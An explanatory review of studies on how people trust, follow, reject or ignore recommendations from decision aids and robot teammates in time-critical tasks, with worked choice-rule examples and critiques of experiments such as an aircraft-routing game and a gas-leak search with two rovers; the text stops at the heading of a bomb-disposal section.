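# Trust in automated decision aids during time-critical team tasks: why people follow, reject or ignore recommendations

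## Trust, reliance and the reasons for an override

A decision aid is a system that recommends an action while a person keeps the final choice. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple one, in which face-recognition software at an airport checkpoint proposes "match" or "mismatch" and a security agent approves or vetoes the proposal. Other aids propose a route to a pilot, a room to a rescue worker, or a robot to an operator who has several to choose from. People follow some of this advice, reject some, and leave some unanswered. Researchers have studied these responses for decades and have often treated them as signs of trust, assuming that people follow aids they trust and override aids they do not. This assumption is frequently right, but a person can also fully believe a recommendation and still have a good reason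 to do something else.

The problem is hardest to untangle when a team has seconds or minutes to act. A task is time-critical when delay itself does harm, so that even good thinking makes the outcome worse if it goes on too long. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, expressed this harm as a penalty for every second of delay. In the simulation behind that work, crews of one or two people flew a scout helicopter and directed four more helicopters by typing commands. During an emergency, each delay in typing raised the probability of losing one of the four for the rest of the mission. If each second of delay loses one point, a ten-second check of an aid's advice is worth making only when it saves more than ten points, on average, by preventing bad decisions.

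In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) count one person and one computer as a team. One person may also direct several robots or vehicles, as Kirlik's solo crews did. The advice is then often about which one to send, and each robot's location, or how the person feels about it, can affect the decision. When several people share an aid, one of them may carry out a recommendation because the group chose it, and Cohen and colleagues warn that social factors other than trust can explain such an action. Theory has mostly dealt with pairs. The model of trust in the National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter by a US expert committee, covers only two agents.

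### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. They place this attitude in a chain taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about the aid ("it found the last two victims") shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the aid, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Reliance is this action, as distinct from what the person feels about the aid.

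Trust in an aid does not always lead to reliance on it. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of using the aid and operators' confidence in their own ability also help shape whether they intend to use it. Lee and See note that an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, but not have the time.

Kirlik's helicopter crews are a good example, although their autopilot carried out a task and a decision aid only recommends one. The autopilot flew at no more than three quarters of the top manual speed and burned more fuel. Its designers therefore expected solo crews to switch it on while typing commands and then take back the controls. None of the five solo crews did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, one hardly ever used it, and two switched between autopilot and manual control in a pattern unrelated to typing.

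Setting the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and a typing session lasted only 5 to 15. Kirlik put such figures into a Markov decision process, a model that works out the best action in each state from the rewards and the average time spent there. If the reward for flying by hand was 1.4 times that for using the autopilot and delay carried no penalty, switching back and forth was best when setting up took one second, but constant manual flight was better once it took more than seven. If the penalty for each second of delay was five times the reward for a second on autopilot, switching was best only when setting up took a second or less. The crews' decision to leave the autopilot off could therefore have been sensible even if they trusted it, but the model can't establish what they were thinking. There were also only five crews, and Kirlik could not measure the penalty precisely.

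Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in. Their paper, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people follow good advice and decline bad advice.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an aid and how well the aid performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. If an aid picks the right search area nine times in ten in clear air but six times in ten in smoke, a person whose trust is calibrated to clear air will overtrust the aid in smoke unless that trust drops. Lee and See use the term specificity for whether trust follows the aid's moment-to-moment performance or only its long-run record, and whether it attaches to one function of a system or to the whole.

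Compliance means doing what a particular recommendation says. Older literature, drawing on research on alarms, uses a narrower meaning, in which compliance is acting when an alarm sounds and reliance is holding back as long as it stays quiet. The two can change separately. *On the relation between reliance and compliance* reports an experiment in which people's readiness to act on an alert stayed fairly stable whether or not the quiet periods were trustworthy, while their readiness to hold back depended partly on how often the alerts were right. Research on decision aids uses reliance more loosely to cover all of a person's behaviour towards the aid, including checking its advice or leaving it switched off.

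Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can appear as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause. They also use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard to the people left doing the rest of it. Misuse and disuse describe behaviour, whereas overtrust and distrust describe attitudes that may lead to it. Dzindolet and colleagues defined misuse and disuse by their results. Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would have brought a better result, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would have. Under this definition, overriding an accurate aid counts as disuse only if the override led to a worse result.

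### Responses to a recommendation

A person who receives a recommendation can respond in at least five ways:

- accept it, and do what it says;
- check it against other information, and then accept it;
- reject it, openly choosing something else;
- ignore it, so that it gets no response at all;
- take manual control, and stop using the aid for the task.

A simple count of compliance groups people who check every recommendation before following it with people who check none, although they treat the aid quite differently. Taking manual control is a larger step than rejecting one piece of advice, and can be harder to reverse. Lee and See observe that operators can watch automation that carries out actions only if they let it run, which may be one reason trust does not fully recover after such a system improves. An aid that only makes recommendations can keep showing them to someone who has stopped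 following them.

An override, in which a person chooses something other than what the aid recommended, leaves more evidence than an ignored recommendation. A person who doesn't respond may never have seen the recommendation, or may have seen it and had no time to answer. They may already have been doing what it proposed, in which case full agreement is recorded as no response. Or they may have disagreed and not bothered to press a button. Only this last case is a rejection, and even then the disagreement may not be about the aid's competence.

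Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three kinds of error. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise that both the automated and the manual option are available. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges what one of the options is worth. In an action error, the operator knowingly takes the option with the lower expected outcome. An operator who does not answer a message may be making any of these errors or none, so an experimenter who scores every unanswered message as distrust is assuming the cause without testing for it.

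### A simple choice rule

The possible reasons for an override are easier to keep apart with a small piece of arithmetic. Suppose that a person gives each option a score and picks the highest:

score = (believed chance of success × value of success) − cost of distance and time + liking for the teammate involved

Nobody makes this calculation in an emergency, but the rule shows which term depends on trust. A person who trusts the aid takes its estimate more or less at face value, so trust affects the believed chance of success. The other terms can change without any change in trust.

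A person can override an aid while believing every figure it gives. In an invented example, success earns 100 points and each metre of travel loses half a point. The aid recommends robot A, which is 40 metres away and has a 90% chance of success. Robot B is 10 metres away and has an 80% chance. Robot A's expected score is 90 − 20 = 70 and robot B's is 80 − 5 = 75, so the person sends B.

If both robots are instead 10 metres away, A scores 85 and B scores 75, so the operator follows the aid's recommendation of A. A preference for B worth 12 points, perhaps because B has worked well with the operator all day, raises B's score to 87 and leads to an override. Low trust in the aid can have the same effect. Without that preference, if the operator thinks the aid's 90% is exaggerated and believes the true figure is 75%, A's score drops to 70, below B's 75.

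| Invented case (B always at 10 m, 80%) | Believed chance for A | Distance to A | Liking for B | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 10 m | 0 | 85 | 75 | A, complies |
| Long distance | 90% | 40 m | 0 | 70 | 75 | B, overrides |
| Favourite teammate | 90% | 10 m | 12 | 85 | 87 | B, overrides |
| Low trust | 75% | 10 m | 0 | 70 | 75 | B, overrides |

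The last three rows look identical in a log of decisions. The first two are preference-driven overrides, which people make because of their own costs, goals or liking for a teammate. The last override is distrust-driven because the person doubts the aid's competence.

In real cases, distance and doubt can combine to cause an override. If A is 25 metres away and the person puts its chance of success at 85%, A scores 72.5 and loses, although neither the extra distance nor the mild doubt would have been enough alone. The stakes also matter. If success is worth 200 points instead of 100, A wins the original 40-metre case by 160 to 155, so the person follows the recommendation without trusting the aid any more than before.

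Evidence suggests that people often override an aid for reasons other than distrust. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments from 1999 in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. After each judgement they saw an automated detector's verdict. At the end they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly drawn trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers. Yet in one of the experiments only 23% justified relying on themselves by saying that they trusted the aid less. Some wrote that a reward should reflect their own performance, which amounts to a liking for oneself in the choice rule.

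These students wrote their reasons after choosing, and people do not always know or admit why they made a choice. They were also betting on completed trials, without time pressure. The 23% is therefore only a rough guide to behaviour in an emergency, but it is strong evidence against treating every override as distrust. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) later took up the same motive in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*. They proposed that the more people have personally invested in doing a job unaided, the less willing they become to use automation.

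### When an override is sound

Whether sending B was a good decision in the 40-metre case depends on what the aid's figures already include. If they give each robot's chance of doing the job once it has arrived, they leave out distance. In that case, the person takes distance into account and the override gains five points, so it is not disuse by Dzindolet and colleagues' definition.

Suppose instead that the figures give the chance of arriving in time and doing the job, and that distance matters only because it can cause a late arrival. The aid has then already accounted for the 40 metres, and a person who subtracts 20 points for them counts them twice. The correct comparison is 90 to 80, so the override lowers the chance of success by ten points. The person's trust in the aid and behaviour are the same in both versions, but in the second the person misunderstands what the figures mean.

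A person told only to send robot A can't tell which version applies, and there are reasons to be wary of both following and rejecting the instruction. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker in fog who asks an aid for a path as a storm approaches. The aid correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. They argue that calibrating trust works well when the goals are settled and the options are known, but misses what matters when the goals are still open. The National Academies committee, however, warns that people may distrust a system because it acts on a wider range of information than they can see.

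Showing the aid's reasoning would let the person check whether it accounts for distance, but it may also suppress sound overrides along with mistaken ones. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment with 752 people who held relevant information that the AI lacked. When participants saw the AI's reasoning, whether in brief or at length, they trusted the AI more, agreed with it more and made less use of what only they knew.

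Liking also raises the question of whose points count. With both robots at 10 metres, the operator who prefers B by 12 points gains two points by their own reckoning by choosing B, but the mission loses ten. If the liking reflects a real advantage, such as easier communication with B, it belongs in the chance of success, and the aid may have missed it. Otherwise, the team loses points because of the operator's affection for B. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce would presumably class the choice as an action error if the operator knew it would hurt the mission.

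### What an experiment must vary

Researchers cannot tell from a single override why a person rejected the advice, so an experiment has to change the possible causes one at a time. It must vary the aid's accuracy while distances and teammates stay fixed, vary travel distance while accuracy stays fixed, and vary which teammate the aid recommends. It should also vary the time available and control how far the advice differs from the person's first judgement. Participants need to know whether the aid has already accounted for distance. Otherwise, researchers cannot distinguish a participant who sensibly corrects for distance the aid ignored from one who counts distance twice.

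Testing several distances is much more informative than testing one. In the invented case, the aid gives A ten more points of expected success than B, and each extra metre offsets half a point. A person who accepts the aid's figures will go up to 20 metres further for A than for B, while a person who believes only half of A's advantage will go up to 10 metres further. The distance at which a person switches from A to B therefore gives some indication of their trust in the aid, provided the experimenter has measured how that person weighs distance against success when no aid is involved.

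Liking one robot more than the other also moves the switching point, but reversing the recommendation separates the effect of liking from that of doubt about the aid. If the aid now gives B the 90% and A the 80%, a person who doubts the aid should discount its advice as much as before. A person who likes B by 12 points will now go up to 44 metres further for B, the recommended robot. When the aid recommended A, the same person wanted A to be 4 metres closer than B, which counts as −4 metres. The average of 44 and −4 is 20 metres, the effect of the aid's advice. Half the difference between them is 24 metres, or 12 points, the effect of liking.

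Making the aid perfect also narrows the possible reasons for an override. In the thesis by Cornelius (2025), *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, some participants could consult an error-free machine during simulated firing decisions, and correct decisions earned zero, three or six points. This design removes any good reason to doubt the aid and varies the value of success separately. Participants may still doubt the aid without good reason, so an experimenter still has to ask them, before they choose, how likely they think each option is to succeed.

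Comparing an automated aid with a human adviser needs similar care. The two usually give different advice, so a preference for the human may only be a preference for what the human recommended. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, suggests holding the advice constant by either misleading participants about its source or selecting human advisers whose recommendations happen to match the AI's.

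## A simulated aircraft mission: accepted, rejected and ignored recommendations

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) tested whether people favour a particular adviser by giving several advisers the same competence and changing only how they looked. In their game, an artificial teammate recommended routes for aircraft. Players accepted about one recommendation in five. The researchers counted the rest as a lack of trust, including those that players had not answered.

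### The game

Researchers at Western Sydney University recruited 32 unpaid adults through a Facebook advertisement, and 31 of them, aged 20 to 56, finished the study. The participants played a simplified air traffic control game called MAHVS (Multiple Autonomous Heterogeneous Vehicle Simulation), in which they guided aircraft to a landing strip at the right of the screen. Aircraft could collide, and enemy fire could destroy any that crossed a red danger zone.

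The teammate's advice appeared over an aircraft as a green tick or arrow. A player could click it to accept, click a red cross to reject, click the aircraft to steer by hand, or do nothing. Each trial counted down from 40 seconds, and any seconds left counted toward the score. The aircraft in each trial were worth 100 points in total, divided according to what they carried, so a jet with 23 passengers was worth 23 points and a drone with 13 kg of supplies 13. Easy trials had four aircraft and hard trials up to eight.

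Gall and Stanton mention no deadline for answering a single recommendation, so the only known limit is the 40 seconds of the trial. They also do not explain what an aircraft did when its recommendation went unanswered, though it presumably stayed on course.

Each player worked with six agents in turn, for four trials each. Three had a man's face and a recorded voice that greeted the player before each trial, and three looked like machines and stayed silent. Within each group, one agent wore one star, one wore two and one wore three. Every player held the rank of two stars. Players saw the agent before and after a trial but not during it. All six agents had a 10% rate of false positives (advice that was not needed) and a 10% rate of false negatives (needed advice that was not given).

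### Silence counted as distrust

Players accepted 1,688 of the 8,195 recommendations in the data, or 20.6%. Gall and Stanton counted these as trust and the other 6,507 as no trust, whether the player had rejected the recommendation, ignored it or taken manual control. Taken literally, this would mean that people distrusted a fairly accurate agent about four times out of five.

The article does not break down the 6,507, so the acceptance rate among recommendations that players answered could be almost anything above 20.6%. The table shows this rate under different assumptions.

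| Assumed share of the 6,507 that players ignored | Ignored | Rejected or steered by hand | Acceptance rate without the ignored cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,507 | 20.6% |
| A quarter | 1,627 | 4,880 | 25.7% |
| Half | 3,254 | 3,253 | 34.2% |
| Three quarters | 4,880 | 1,627 | 50.9% |
| Nine tenths | 5,856 | 651 | 72.2% |

Counting ignored recommendations separately would leave acceptance at 20.6% but change the interpretation of the other 6,507. If players ignored half of those, for example, they openly turned down or bypassed only about 40% of all recommendations and did not respond to about another 40%.

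Manual control is also ambiguous. A player who sees an arrow, agrees with it and steers the aircraft that way by hand has done what the agent recommended, but this counts as no trust.

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people direct simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Participants could inspect a recommended flight path before accepting or rejecting it. If they didn't respond within a minute, the researchers classed the recommendation as ignored rather than rejected. This separate category doesn't show why someone didn't respond, but it avoids treating busy participants as sceptical.

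### Rank, appearance, cargo and difficulty

Gall and Stanton analysed acceptance with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a trial multiplies the odds that a player accepts a recommendation. Odds are acceptances divided by non-acceptances, so the overall odds were 1,688 ÷ 6,507, or 0.26. For a human-like three-star agent in an easy trial with passengers, the estimated odds were 0.45, or an acceptance rate of 31%. A hard trial multiplied those odds by 0.43, lowering the acceptance rate to about 16%.

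| Comparison | Odds ratio for acceptance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like agent against human-like | 0.68 | 0.57 to 0.82 |
| One-star agent against three-star | 1.56 | 1.29 to 1.88 |
| Two-star agent against three-star | 1.07 | 0.89 to 1.28 |
| Supplies against passengers | 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.15 |
| Hard trial against easy | 0.43 | 0.37 to 0.49 |

Players accepted recommendations more readily from one-star agents than from three-star agents, whether the agent was human-like or machine-like. Among human-like agents, the odds of acceptance were 1.53 times as high for one star as for three. Among machine-like agents, they were 1.68 times as high for one star and 1.86 times as high for two stars as for three. The researchers had expected players to defer to a three-star human-like agent, much as soldiers tend to trust a superior, and to ignore the rank of a machine-like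 one.

Cargo made no difference by itself, but it changed the effect of appearance. Multiplying the model's terms for combinations of appearance, rank and cargo shows that players were more likely to accept advice from the human-like agent in only some conditions. At three stars, the odds of acceptance for the machine-like agent were 0.68 times those for the human-like one. At one star, they were about half as high when the aircraft carried passengers and equal when it carried supplies. At two stars with supplies, they were about 1.5 times as high.

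Gall and Stanton urge caution about the results on trust and difficulty because the data contain far more recommendations from hard trials (6,146) than from easy ones (2,049), and this imbalance also varied with the agent's rank and appearance. Each player had 12 trials of each kind, but the agents gave about three times as much advice in the hard ones.

Gall and Stanton give a second caveat about the rank results. After each trial, players rated their teammate on a seven-point scale from follower to leader, and the average ratings for the six agents all fell between 3.75 and 3.95. The stars had no detectable effect on who seemed to be in charge. Gall and Stanton suggest that players were rating the agent's performance in the trial they had just finished. That is plausible, but it leaves little evidence that players thought of the agents as superiors and subordinates. The human-like agents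 also had slightly different faces and hair, but this can't explain the differences among the machine-like agents, which were identical apart from their stars.

The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because the 8,195 recommendations went to only 31 people, each with their own habits, and the reported model has no term for the individual player. The model also failed a standard goodness-of-fit test, though with so many observations that test can detect quite small discrepancies.

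### Workload and the position of the aircraft

Workload could explain a large share of the ignored recommendations. The 31 players flew 372 easy and 372 hard trials, averaging 5.5 recommendations per easy trial and 16.5 per hard one. Even if every trial lasted the full 40 seconds, a new recommendation appeared about every seven seconds in easy trials and every 2.4 seconds in hard ones. If reading a recommendation, judging it and clicking takes five seconds, a player could answer eight in a trial. That is enough for an average easy trial but less than half of the recommendations in a hard one, even for a player who trusts the agent completely and never steers an aircraft by hand.

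The odds ratio for difficulty fits this account. If it applied evenly across the whole sample, players accepted about 32% of recommendations in easy trials and 17% in hard ones, or about 1.8 per easy trial and 2.8 per hard trial. Players accepted more recommendations when they were busy, and their acceptance rate fell only because the number of recommendations grew faster.

A similar calculation weakens the finding on rank. Agents of each rank took part in 248 trials, but three-star agents made 3,231 recommendations, two-star agents 2,729 and one-star agents 2,235, or roughly 13, 11 and 9 per trial. Gall and Stanton do not explain the difference. If players had accepted the same number of recommendations from each rank, the odds of acceptance would still have been 1.60 times as high for one-star agents as for three-star agents, very close to the reported 1.56. The apparent preference for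 subordinates may therefore mostly reflect how many recommendations each agent made. Players' neglect of three-star agents could also have raised those agents' count, if the game repeated recommendations that players had ignored.

This problem affects the result for appearance less. Human-like agents made 10.7 recommendations per trial and machine-like agents made 11.3. If participants had accepted equal numbers from each, the odds ratio would be 0.94, much closer to 1 than the 0.68 in the table.

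An aircraft's position could matter as much as workload. A player can safely leave a recommendation unanswered when the aircraft has a clear path to the landing strip, but not when it is about to enter the danger zone. Two aircraft at opposite ends of the screen take longer to deal with than two side by side. A player short of time also has reason to save the 23-point jet before the 13-point drone. In the choice rule, these are differences in cost and value.

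To find out why players ignored some recommendations, the researchers would need the time of every recommendation and the position of every aircraft at that moment. If players mostly ignored advice about aircraft in no danger, they were setting priorities. If they ignored advice about an aircraft heading into enemy fire while nothing else needed their attention, doubt about the agent would be a much better explanation. Gall and Stanton report no such analysis.

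A heavy workload does not always reduce compliance. Hartzler and colleagues note that it may lead operators to rely more on an untrustworthy system, though later work from the same research programme found only a weak link. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with four accompanying drones. The system labelled radar signals as real targets or decoys, and participants complied much more in missions where its advice was accurate throughout or at first.

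People who reported a higher workload complied less in one of the four missions (a correlation of −0.51), but workload and compliance were not significantly related in the other three. The first three recommendations in that mission were wrong, so checking bad advice may have added to some participants' workload. Scielzo and Lin also suspect that their extra task, avoiding hostile boats, was not demanding enough. Their participants received at most five recommendations in a mission of up to 15 minutes, so the experiment is a poor guide to a game that produced one every few seconds.

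### Preference for one artificial teammate over another

All six agents had the same error rates, so differences in competence can't explain why players accepted more recommendations from some than from others. Players may have believed that a human-like agent was more competent, or liked it better. Gall and Stanton did not ask players to estimate each agent's accuracy, so their data can't show which explanation is correct.

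The players' own explanations do not settle the matter either. Some wrote that they trusted the three-star human-like agent most because of its stars and human features, although the acceptance rates suggest that players were less willing to follow high-ranked agents. Others said they trusted rank at first and later judged the advice itself. Gall and Stanton propose that their Australian participants disliked taking orders from above, and the participants did average only 2.91 out of 7 on a questionnaire about deference to authority. Gall and Stanton do not report whether the players with the lowest scores accepted the least advice from three-star agents.

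Blame followed a similar pattern. On a seven-point scale, players blamed the three-star human-like agent 0.62 points more than the one-star human-like agent, and 0.92 points more after hard missions. After hard missions, they blamed the one-star human-like agent 0.73 points less than the one-star machine-like agent. Gall and Stanton conclude that people take more of the blame themselves when working with a low-ranking human-like agent. However, the scale's two statements covered only the partner's responsibility, so players who blamed the partner less may have blamed the mission's difficulty rather than themselves.

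Two papers from 2025 compared blame for humans and machines, without varying rank, and reached different results. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked people to judge written scenarios about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants placed more blame on agents that broke a norm, and in the first two of the three studies, whether the agent was a human or a machine made no difference. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) found that 321 participants tended to hold the AI more responsible than the person for the results of a shared decision.

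Evidence on human-likeness is also mixed. *It's a disaster!* (SharifHeravi, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with the same aircraft game. Its 36 players considered the more human-like agent less competent and less trustworthy, even though the agents were equally competent. Gall and Stanton add that acceptance rates in that experiment did not differ significantly. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a Lund University thesis that used videos of agents, concludes that people may base trust more on performance than on human-like looks or behaviour. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, describes an experiment in which signs of an agent's ability and goodwill predicted whether people complied with its requests, while signs of integrity were less informative.

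Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment directly, but a later team study suggests that first impressions of this kind may fade. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people at first rated a teammate presented as an AI as less helpful, and less of a leader, than a human in the same role. By the third session the gap was negligible. Players of the aircraft game spent less than three minutes in action with each agent.

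## Travel distance and the choice of teammate: two search robots and a bomb-disposal game

The aircraft game did not show how far liking and distance shaped players' choices. An experiment in Bristol in December 2023 gives clearer evidence on both. Participants chose freely between two robots of the same model doing the same job, while a tracking system recorded everyone's position. They worked more with one robot than with the other, and most said they chose which one to call by how near it was.

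### Two rovers and a search for gas leaks

Two papers describe the experiment. Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, analyse how people and robots moved, while Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, concentrate on trust ratings and interviews. The researchers, from the universities of Bristol and Birmingham, recruited 22 people at a former department store. One was a police officer and another a firefighter, and none had more than limited experience with robots. Each participant played a firefighter checking about 200 square metres for gas leaks after a fire, with help from two small rovers, one with a red flag and the other with a blue one. Two hidden experimenters steered the rovers, but no participant said they suspected this.

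Participants used a tablet to scan ten codes. Five stood for safe valves and earned one point each. The other five stood for damaged pipes and earned five points each, but only if the participant called one of two rovers and waited ten seconds while it pointed its camera at a second code near the floor. Between calls, the red rover travelled clockwise round the edge of the space and the blue rover travelled anticlockwise.

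For half of the participants, the rovers stopped responding between the third and sixth minutes. The tablet displayed a warning about a possible communications problem and then, after every call, a message that the robot was unavailable.

| Average per participant | Full contact | Contact lost for three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the mission (questionnaire) | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Joint tasks with the blue rover | 2.7 | 3.2 |
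| Joint tasks with the red rover | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Messages to the blue rover | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Messages to the red rover | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| Length of mission | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

The difference in trust after the mission was statistically significant. Average trust in the group that lost contact fell from 73.3% before the mission to 60.5% after it, but this fall was not significant. The researchers' test treated the ratings before and after as if they came from different people, which makes a fall harder to detect.

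Lower trust did not lead to noticeably less reliance. Participants who had lost contact completed 4.4 joint tasks on average, against 4.9 in the other group, and the analysis found no effect of the interruption. They had little reason to avoid joint tasks, because these were worth five times as much as solo tasks and required a rover. Milivojevic and colleagues suggest that participants were committed enough to the mission to go back for these tasks once contact returned.

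The number of messages would be an even worse guide to trust. The group that trusted the rovers less sent them nearly three times as many messages, largely because the rovers were not answering. When one rover did not answer, participants most often tried the other one first, which may be why messages to the two rovers rose to almost the same level.

### Nearness and liking

In the interviews, 14 of the 22 participants named nearness as the critical factor in choosing a rover. The choice rule predicts this for two robots that people consider equally capable and like equally well. The rovers had a top speed of about 0.4 metres per second, so one 4 metres away needed at least 10 seconds to arrive and one 16 metres away needed at least 40. With the ten-second scan, the joint task would take at least 20 seconds with the nearer rover and 50 with the farther one, so a participant who trusted both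 equally would have good reason to keep calling the nearer one.

The blue rover was usually the nearer one, apparently because of the demonstration before the mission. Participants practised on two codes that lay anticlockwise from the starting point. They had to scan these codes again once the mission began, so they tended to set off anticlockwise, in the same direction as the blue rover. In the tracking data, participants in both groups were significantly closer to blue than to red. This difference in distance is enough to explain why people worked with blue more, without appealing to its appearance or performance.

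Some participants did come to like the blue robot. One called it a favourite because it was closest and had gone the same way round. Another found it more dependable because it was "following me" and working as part of the team, although it was driving a set route that happened to match the participant's. Participants may therefore have liked the robot because it was near, rather than the reverse.

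Once someone likes a rover, they may call it even when the other is nearer. The totals can't show whether this happened, because the favourite was usually also the closer rover. The researchers recorded both calls and positions, so they could count how often people called the farther rover, but neither paper reports this. A new experiment could also hold the demonstration on the clockwise side for half the participants. If red became the favourite in that half, people would have come to like it because it was nearer.

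Participants did not always think better of a rover for being close. One thought the blue rover was moving at half the speed of the red one, although their hardware was identical and their speeds were about the same. During the interruption, participants found it especially frustrating when a rover right beside them was "unavailable".

No aid recommended a rover in this experiment, so the results show what drives people's choice of teammate without advice. If an aid had recommended the red rover, the extra wait and, for some participants, an attachment to the blue rover would have counted against following the recommendation, even if they believed all the information the aid provided.

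### Movement synchrony as a signal of trust

Nobody wants to stop a firefighter in a burning building to fill in a questionnaire. Webb and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trust in the way people moved. They reasoned that a person who works comfortably with a robot will coordinate with it, so that the two speed up and slow down in similar ways. They tested this in five steps:

1. Ultrasound beacons on the participant's hard hat and on the rovers recorded their positions, which gave the speed of each over time.
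2. The researchers selected the periods when a participant and a rover were within 2 metres of each other, which they took as the range in which trust develops.
3. They compared the two series of speeds using cross-approximate entropy. In its standard form, this measure takes a short run of readings from one series, finds similar runs in the other and checks how often the pair stays similar for one more reading.
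4. The measure turns these frequencies into a score by averaging their logarithms and reversing the sign. If similar runs stayed similar 90% of the time, the score would be about 0.11, and if they did so only half of the time it would be 0.69. A lower score therefore means greater synchrony.
5. For each participant who lost contact, the researchers subtracted the score before the third minute from the score after the sixth. They then compared this change with the change in the participant's trust questionnaire.

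Among participants who lost contact, the correlation between the two changes was −0.65 for the blue rover (p = 0.04) and −0.42 for the red one (p = 0.23). People whose movements became less synchronised with blue's tended to lose more trust. For the group with full contact, the researchers compared the periods before and after the third minute. The correlations were positive but far from significant, at 0.34 for blue and 0.18 for red.

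This is weak evidence. The tracking data for one person in each group were lost, so each correlation comes from about ten people. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the blue result runs from roughly −0.91 to −0.03, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. Only one of the four correlations tested was significant. If there were no real relationships and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 19%.

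Even a reliable correlation could have several causes. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people may have struggled to get back into a rhythm with the rover after three minutes without its help, and that some may have lost trust in the communications link rather than the rovers. Hidden human operators drove the rovers, so any change in synchrony could also have come partly from their driving. The measure covers only rovers within 2 metres, so it provides no information about a distant robot that an aid might recommend calling.

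### A robot that declines to help

Unlike the rovers in Bristol, which ignored calls because of a supposed fault, the robot in *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned down a request because it had something more important to do. In this later study, 38 people played a computer game in which they searched a burning building with a robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, they called the robot to a fire and it declined, because it was helping someone evacuate out of the player's sight. The robot told half of the players only that it was busy, and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions it came 30 seconds later.

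Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. The refusal lowered the average from 8.11 to 4.26 without an explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with one, so the explanation did little to reduce the initial drop. It seems to have helped trust recover afterwards, as the average at the end was 7.89 with the explanation and 6.21 without it, a significant difference (p = 0.026).

The longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives less support to this account. Scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. These falls are nearly the same size, so they are poor evidence that the explanation made a difference, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was statistically significant.

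The game also could not show whether players who lost trust would have relied on the robot less, because they had to use it for some of the fires. Webb and colleagues point out that people might have avoided it if they had been free to.

### Keeping trust good enough for the task

If trust can halve in a moment and recover within minutes, restoring it fully after every setback may be unnecessary. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust just high enough for the task. That level depends on the situation, so a drone flying near civilians requires much more trust than a slow rover mapping an empty building.

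When trust is lower than the task requires, a robot can try to raise it, for example by explaining itself. A person can also take over more of the control, so that the task requires less trust. If trust is too high for what the robot can do, the robot can lower it by warning about its limits. The proposal therefore resembles trust calibration, but it adds a minimum level of trust that changes with the mission.

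For this to work during a mission, the system has to estimate trust from behaviour. Webb and Hunt suggest feeding signals such as movement synchrony into a Bayesian belief network, a model that would update the probability of trust as evidence arrives. They also list possible signs that trust in a robot has dropped, such as people giving it fewer tasks, overriding it more often or keeping farther away from it.

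The Bristol experiment shows how such signals could mislead. Participants who set off anticlockwise stayed farther from the red rover and gave it fewer tasks, but they may have trusted it as much as the blue one. A system that took distance as a sign of distrust might try to repair trust unnecessarily. It would need to know where people had reason to go before it could infer anything about trust from their distance. Webb and Hunt accept that the evidence for these signals needs strengthening.

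They also plan to measure reliance by letting people choose whether to give part of a task to a robot or do it themselves. That choice is easier to interpret than distance alone, but it still depends on how long the robot would take to arrive.

### The bomb-disposal game

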